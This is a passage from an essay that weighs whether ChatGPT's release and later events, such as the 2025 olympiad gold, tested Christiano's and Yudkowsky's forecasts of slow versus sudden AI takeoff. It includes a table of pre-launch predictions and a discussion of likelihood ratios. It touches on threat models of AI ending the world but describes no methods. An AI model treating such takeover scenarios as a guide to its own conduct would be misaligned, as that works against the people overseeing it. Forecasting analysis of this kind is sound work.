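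The premise is much more plausible over a period of years. At least four laboratories had capable chatbots by late 2022, and it seems unlikely that all of them would have kept theirs private until 2025. The premise is also more plausible for research than for products. OpenAI published much of its work on RLHF, and other laboratories were not far behind. The largest delay came after the research, when companies had to decide who could use the models and whether anyone would want to.

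Christiano can fairly say that his premise allows for this. He expected jumps in areas that had received little attention, and chat assistants were such an area in 2022, when OpenAI projected less than $30 million in revenue from all its products. With the money now going into AI, companies are much less likely to overlook another consumer product as big as ChatGPT. But this defense makes the premise less useful for forecasting. Go and chat looked neglected in hindsight, after DeepMind had won and ChatGPT had 100 million users. To predict where the next jump might come from, forecasters have to know which possibilities nobody is exploring, and they are least likely to have thought of those.

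For the premise to hold, several groups must also be able to search for improvements to the same model. While a laboratory keeps a model in-house, only its own staff can discover what a small change would do to it. In 2022 OpenAI's staff were focused on GPT-4, and many of the outsiders who might have corrected their mistake needed the company's approval to launch anything.

A trend that is smooth over years is also less reassuring when progress is fast. At the average rate METR measured since 2019, the length of the tasks AI can complete roughly triples in ten months. At the rate since 2024, it grows about elevenfold in that time. If the industry took as long to notice the value of a new model today as it did in 2022, the overhang would be much larger.

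## Which earlier predictions the release tested

Most readings of ChatGPT came after people knew how the launch had gone. Christiano and Yudkowsky had already argued about the future of AI in 2021, when neither could fit his forecasts to the outcome, but they had trouble finding forecasts on which they disagreed. At the end of their published September debate, Christiano said their dispute didn't seem to lead to many different predictions in advance. He accepted that, but he thought Yudkowsky should in that case stop taking credit for having been right.

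### What makes an event a test

An event tests two rival views if people made their predictions beforehand, the views implied different probabilities for the event, and anyone can tell afterwards whether it happened. The further the likelihood ratio is from 1, the stronger the test.

Suppose that in 2021 a gradualist gives a 60% chance that some chatbot will have 100 million users by 2024, and a believer in sudden takeoff gives 50%. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If it happens, the gradualist's probability was 1.2 times as high, so an undecided observer should become 55% confident in the gradualist view. Suppose the two also give 80% and 4% chances that AI will push world economic growth to 10% in some year before takeoff. If it does, the ratio is 20, and an undecided observer should become 95% confident in the gradualist view. If takeoff arrives without such a year, the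 ratio is nearly 5 in favor of the sudden view. The growth forecast is therefore a much stronger test of the two views, even though the chatbot would get far more attention.

In *On being wrong about AI* (2023), Aaronson recalled thinking in 2014 that somebody could build a vastly better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. He assumed the experts had a good reason for not trying. The idea was very close to what happened, but it doesn't count as a forecast because he published this recollection a year after ChatGPT came out.

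A forecast that both sides share can't help decide between them either. In the conversation between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, also from September 2021, Christiano described a demanding Turing test in which capable judges get several attempts to learn how to tell an AI from a person. He didn't expect any AI to pass it before world output had doubled in four years, and Yudkowsky didn't expect one to pass before the end of the world. An AI that passed today would therefore surprise them both.

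The outcome can also be hard to interpret. *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* lists "fast" and "slow" takeoff among the widely used concepts that make AI safety debates less productive, because people define them in several ways. A forecast of a "slow takeoff" can therefore be right under one definition and wrong under another.

### Ten forecasts from before the launch

The forecasts in the table come from Christiano's *Takeoff speeds*, from Yudkowsky's 2021 conversations with Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Richard Ngo, and from *What 2026 looks like*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published in August 2021. Cotra and Ngo work on forecasting AI and its risks. A forecast counts as weakly tested if ChatGPT was only slight evidence for one side or if the result is hard to interpret.

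| Forecast | Effect of the release | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2018: world output will double in four years before it first doubles in one | Untouched | Nobody expected a chatbot to do this |
| Yudkowsky, 2021: world output will stay on trend until AI ends the world | Untouched | Both sides expected ordinary growth in 2022 |
| Christiano, 2021: income from coding models will start small and double every year | Untouched | ChatGPT was a different product |
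| Christiano, 2021: usefulness will rise smoothly, in steps that depend on release decisions | Weakly tested | It fits, but so would almost any jump |
| Christiano, 2021: Nvidia will lose ground to other companies exposed to AI | Weakly tested | The boom after the launch went against him |
| Yudkowsky, 2021: a jump in income is likeliest in lightly regulated software | Weakly tested | It fits, but he was reluctant to bet on it |
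| Christiano, 2021: more layers and perhaps a new training objective will be enough to reach human level | Weakly tested | It fits, but ChatGPT was far from human level |
| Yudkowsky, 2021: AI trained like GPT-3 will reach its limits below a "village idiot" | Weakly tested | Later models were a much better test |
| Yudkowsky, 2021: GPT-3 is some evidence for scaling | Untouched | He had already made the concession |
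| Kokotajlo, 2021: companies will have entertaining but erratic chatbots in 2022 | Tested | He was right, but both takeoff views allow it |

### Growth and income

Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on trend because many separate processes contribute to it, and speeding up one leaves bottlenecks at the others. He also told Ngo, in their published exchange, that companies would build industries where humans did most of the work and AI did one task, collect the profit and not attempt anything more ambitious. World output has not visibly left its trend. That fits his view, but it is poor evidence against Christiano, whose forecast didn't require an economic upheaval by 2026.

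Christiano suggested a milder test, a single year of 10% world economic growth before the end, which he thought very likely. Yudkowsky said this was possible under his own model too, but that he would be fairly comfortable agreeing that Christiano's prophecy was starting to come true if AI had clearly caused the growth and it wasn't just a recovery from the pandemic. World growth has not come close to 10% in any year since.

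Christiano made a riskier forecast about Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had just introduced. He thought it was not yet useful, but guessed that its value would quickly reach a level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Starting from $10 million in 2021, that gives $320 million in 2026. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two years and programmers everywhere adopted it.

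Later AI sales, rather than ChatGPT's release, tested this forecast. If even a tenth of Anthropic's $17 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2026 came from programming, that quarter's programming revenue was five times what Christiano's curve allows for the whole year. He was right that imperfect systems would earn money first, but he greatly underestimated how fast their revenue would grow. Yudkowsky had allowed for such a leap, but also for almost any other outcome.

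Yudkowsky said that if he had to bet on where a jump in income would come, he would choose lightly regulated businesses such as programming tools and AI companions. A free chatbot for the general public is close to this, so his guess deserves a little credit. He also told Christiano that GPT-3 had very few applications because it was not quite right and not quite complete, like a car that can handle 99% of situations on the road and is therefore almost worthless. Christiano thought a bigger problem was that GPT-3 was "still really dumb". People used ChatGPT even though it was far from reliable. That favors Christiano slightly, although a mistake in a chat usually does much less harm than one on the road.

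He also said, as a rough rule, that he would be surprised if research produced something worth much more than it cost. A tenfold return would not surprise him in a case picked because it had worked. OpenAI projected spending more than $416 million on computing and data in 2022, so ChatGPT could have been worth over $4 billion without breaking the rule. It has almost certainly been worth more since then, but much of its later value comes from models that cost far more to build, and nobody can say how much comes from the original release.

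Christiano's forecast about Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, is easier to judge. He estimated that Nvidia was selling its chips at a tenfold markup and thought competitors such as Google would erode its lead. He expected its shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, and offered TSMC, which manufactures the chips, as a comparison. He said he had already lost a similar bet over the previous year, when his semiconductor shares rose 50% and Nvidia's rose 70%. Over the next four years, Nvidia's shares rose several times as much as TSMC's, largely during the boom that followed ChatGPT.

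This counts somewhat against the competition premise, since a valuable lead lasted longer than Christiano expected. But share prices also reflect demand, which grew enormously. He also predicted an "eventual" move away from Nvidia's chips, without giving a date by which the markup had to fall.

### Sudden gains and the missing key idea

In the same debate, Christiano predicted that the usefulness of AI would basically rise smoothly, "with step sizes determined by arbitrary decisions about when to release something". This describes ChatGPT well, given how long OpenAI had had the underlying model. But almost any jump in usable ability can be described as a smooth rise plus an arbitrary release date, so the fit is only weak evidence for his prediction.

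He was more specific when Cotra and Yudkowsky asked him what would suggest he was living in Yudkowsky's world. He named three signs. The first was a big mismatch between what AI seemed technically able to do and what it could do in practice, and the second was low growth of AI overall. The third was a change of method that improved a model as much as making it ten times larger, on a task that ought to have economic value. He expected perhaps one such change for any important task, so it would matter how many occurred.

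RLHF comes close to this last sign, since people liked a small InstructGPT model's answers as much as those of a far larger untuned model. But Christiano was referring to a model's "loss", its error on its training task, not to people's preferences. He is also unlikely to have meant that a method he had helped develop would overturn his view. I'd count the result as slight evidence for Yudkowsky's view, though it was known before ChatGPT.

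Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed more clearly about what would fix GPT-3's apparent failure to understand what was going on. Christiano's view, as he and his colleagues record it, was that adding layers and perhaps changing the training objective would be enough. Yudkowsky expected it to take a big architectural innovation. Instruction tuning changes the training objective, and ChatGPT seemed less confused than GPT-3, so the release was slight evidence for Christiano's view. It didn't contradict Yudkowsky, who thought a model around GPT-6 might convince a casual examiner that it was smart, mostly by fooling people.

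They then tried to define a big innovation. Christiano named possible changes to the network, and Yudkowsky said whether each was large or small. He called one borderline. He was tempted to call another small, even though sending different inputs to different parts of the network was in some sense a considerable departure. Christiano said that by these standards big changes were already arriving more than once a year. Yudkowsky answered that it was easy to find a big change to try, but much harder to find one that worked. Without a better definition, each could interpret the next successful model in his own favor.

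Before the release, Yudkowsky had already conceded that GPT-3's abilities were "some evidence for the Dario viewpoint", meaning the view of Dario Amodei, a believer in scaling who had led research at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic. Ngo had asked him how strongly those abilities supported Christiano's view over his own. Yudkowsky considered Amodei's view close to Christiano's, but credited Amodei because he had made something like an advance prediction. Yudkowsky still doubted that simply extending GPT-3 to 300 trillion parameters, about 1,700 times its size, and training it on far more data would produce human-equivalent performance.

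By his own account, Yudkowsky had changed his mind somewhat before ChatGPT existed. He had already taken into account many of the abilities that the public discovered in 2022, so counting them again would exaggerate the evidence against him.

Aaronson, who had discussed AI with Yudkowsky on a podcast in 2009, later said he thought Yudkowsky had expected somebody to discover a revolutionary "key" to AI. Instead, progress came from scaling up neural networks, in a way that neither of them had foreseen. This counts against the version of the discontinuity view in which a single insight makes the difference. It also counts against Aaronson's position in 2009, as he admits, since he had thought superhuman AI might be thousands of years away.

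His remark is easy to overinterpret. ChatGPT and later reasoning models relied on new kinds of training as well as scaling. Yudkowsky also raised the possibility in 2021 that the decisive system would be the first to keep improving as developers gave it more computing power. Past success with scaling doesn't rule out a threshold at a larger scale.

### Kokotajlo's chatbots

*What 2026 looks like* is Kokotajlo's year-by-year scenario, which ends in 2026 without a takeoff. For 2022, he imagined that the leading companies would tune large models to answer questions or work as engaging chatbots. People would enjoy talking to the chatbots and be willing to pay for it, but the chatbots would be erratic, intellectuals would find them shallow, and they would not be much use for anything very important. For 2023, he expected larger models and growing excitement.

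ChatGPT appeared nearly 16 months after he published this, in the year he had named. He correctly predicted the kind of product, its main weakness and much of its appeal. He was less accurate about its usefulness, because programmers and students soon used it for plenty of serious work.

The success is good evidence that Kokotajlo understood where the technology was going. It also weakens the claim that nobody could have seen ChatGPT coming, although popular chatbots were easier to foresee than one website having a million users in five days. But the scenario is weak evidence about takeoff, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because both views allow it. Christiano could accept it as the next step in a trend, and Yudkowsky could accept it as shallow AI earning a little money before the real danger arrived.

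### The mathematics olympiad bet

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a question on which their predictions differed enough to be useful. Yudkowsky first named several things that seemed likelier if Christiano's view was right than if his own was, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year and someone spending $10 trillion to train an AI model. Christiano didn't expect many such programmers, and thought spending on that scale would come only after people had faced the main danger from AI. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual competition for the world's best high-school students.

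Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, from February 2022, records the terms of the bet. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 could win gold at it, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem.

The likelihood ratio determined how much each of them won or lost. If an AI succeeded, the ratio would be 16 ÷ 8, or 2, which is one bit in Yudkowsky's favor. If none did, it would be 92 ÷ 84, or about 1.1, which is roughly an eighth of a bit in Christiano's favor. He would have needed about eight such wins to make up for one loss. This is fair because the person who thinks an event unlikely should usually win.

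In July 2025, the last opportunity, an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard under the rules for human contestants, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025). It had two sessions of four and a half hours, worked without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind also reached gold but waited until the following Monday to announce it, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). Christiano confirmed the result, and a prediction market on the bet paid those who had bet on success.

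Someone had to judge even this question. Yudkowsky had originally spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano wanted an AI built before the contest. On the page for the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, traders argued over whether a newer model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems if it had never seen them. Before anyone knew the outcome, Christiano ruled that he would consider only the 2025 olympiad.

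Before ChatGPT's launch, nobody had recorded each side's probability that a chatbot would reach a given number of users or have a given effect on investment, or agreed who would judge the result, so people could decide what the launch meant after seeing it. For the olympiad, by contrast, Christiano had published that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 2.3. His revenue argument, applied to Anthropic's sales alone, gives a ratio of 2.8 in the opposite direction, so the two nearly cancel out.

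He had also said the change should be smaller if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problem. This happened in 2025, when both companies' systems solved five of the six problems and failed on the last.

The bet tested Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasts better than it tested their theories. Christiano warned in advance that he was mostly testing an intuition about a field he had never worked in. There was almost no trend to extrapolate, little money had gone into automated theorem proving, and proofs had little economic value. His theory allows jumps in neglected areas like this one. Another participant thought most people in deep learning would have given an even higher probability than Yudkowsky, and Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy about the bet. An optimist about AI could have won it without expecting a sudden takeoff.

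The way AI reached gold complicates both sides' interpretations. OpenAI attributed its result to general methods rather than a narrow olympiad system, so Christiano can't easily dismiss it as a success in a field that few people cared about. But Google DeepMind had reached the silver-medal standard a year earlier, so progress towards gold had at least one visible intermediate step, although it was faster than Christiano expected. After the result, one reader admitted losing track of the underlying disagreement and suggested that people had confused slow timelines with smooth takeoff because Christiano seemed to believe in both.

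### Whether evidence about takeoff has arrived

In 2025 several people argued about takeoff speeds in replies to short posts by Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher. One asked what evidence since 2018 could have changed anybody's mind. The four-year doubling of world output in Christiano's definition had not happened, and AI had no discernible effect on output. The commenter concluded that takeoff in this sense had not started, so there had been little chance to observe whether it would be slow.

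Another participant thought takeoff had begun and that earlier models of it had been too simple. Forecasters had treated takeoff as the time between AGI and superintelligence, and hadn't imagined a stage in which AI was fairly general and better than most people in some areas but still weak in others. AI had reached that stage, and it was already making programmers and mathematicians more productive.

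The first commenter replied that Christiano's argument was largely about society. Christiano had expected weaker AI to transform the world before very powerful AI arrived, with output perhaps growing by 50% a year before it grew by 100%. He thought years would probably separate those stages. The world of 2025 had plainly not been transformed in this way, so anyone who believed that takeoff had begun or was only a couple of years away was describing something much closer to what Christiano would call a fast takeoff. The commenter held neither belief.

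I find this argument convincing as far as Christiano's definition goes, but the intervening years have still tested how quickly AI would move through the human range. Yudkowsky joined the same exchange to confirm that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein". In 2021 he had told Ngo that it would be quite weird to spend a long time with AIs that could converse like people and run their own companies but were still not much good at science. Christiano had predicted that AI would move slowly through the human range on many tasks. ChatGPT was part of that test because it made humanlike conversation familiar, but only later models could show how long the rest of the range would take. Yudkowsky's admission concerned only progress within that range, not how far or fast AI might go beyond it.

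The lack of faster economic growth could still become strong evidence. Suppose world output grows by 3% in both 2025 and 2026. It would then have to grow by about 37% a year in 2027 and 2028 to complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2028. Christiano's 2018 forecast will have failed if AI leaves growth near its usual rate until output doubles within a single year, even if test scores rose smoothly beforehand.
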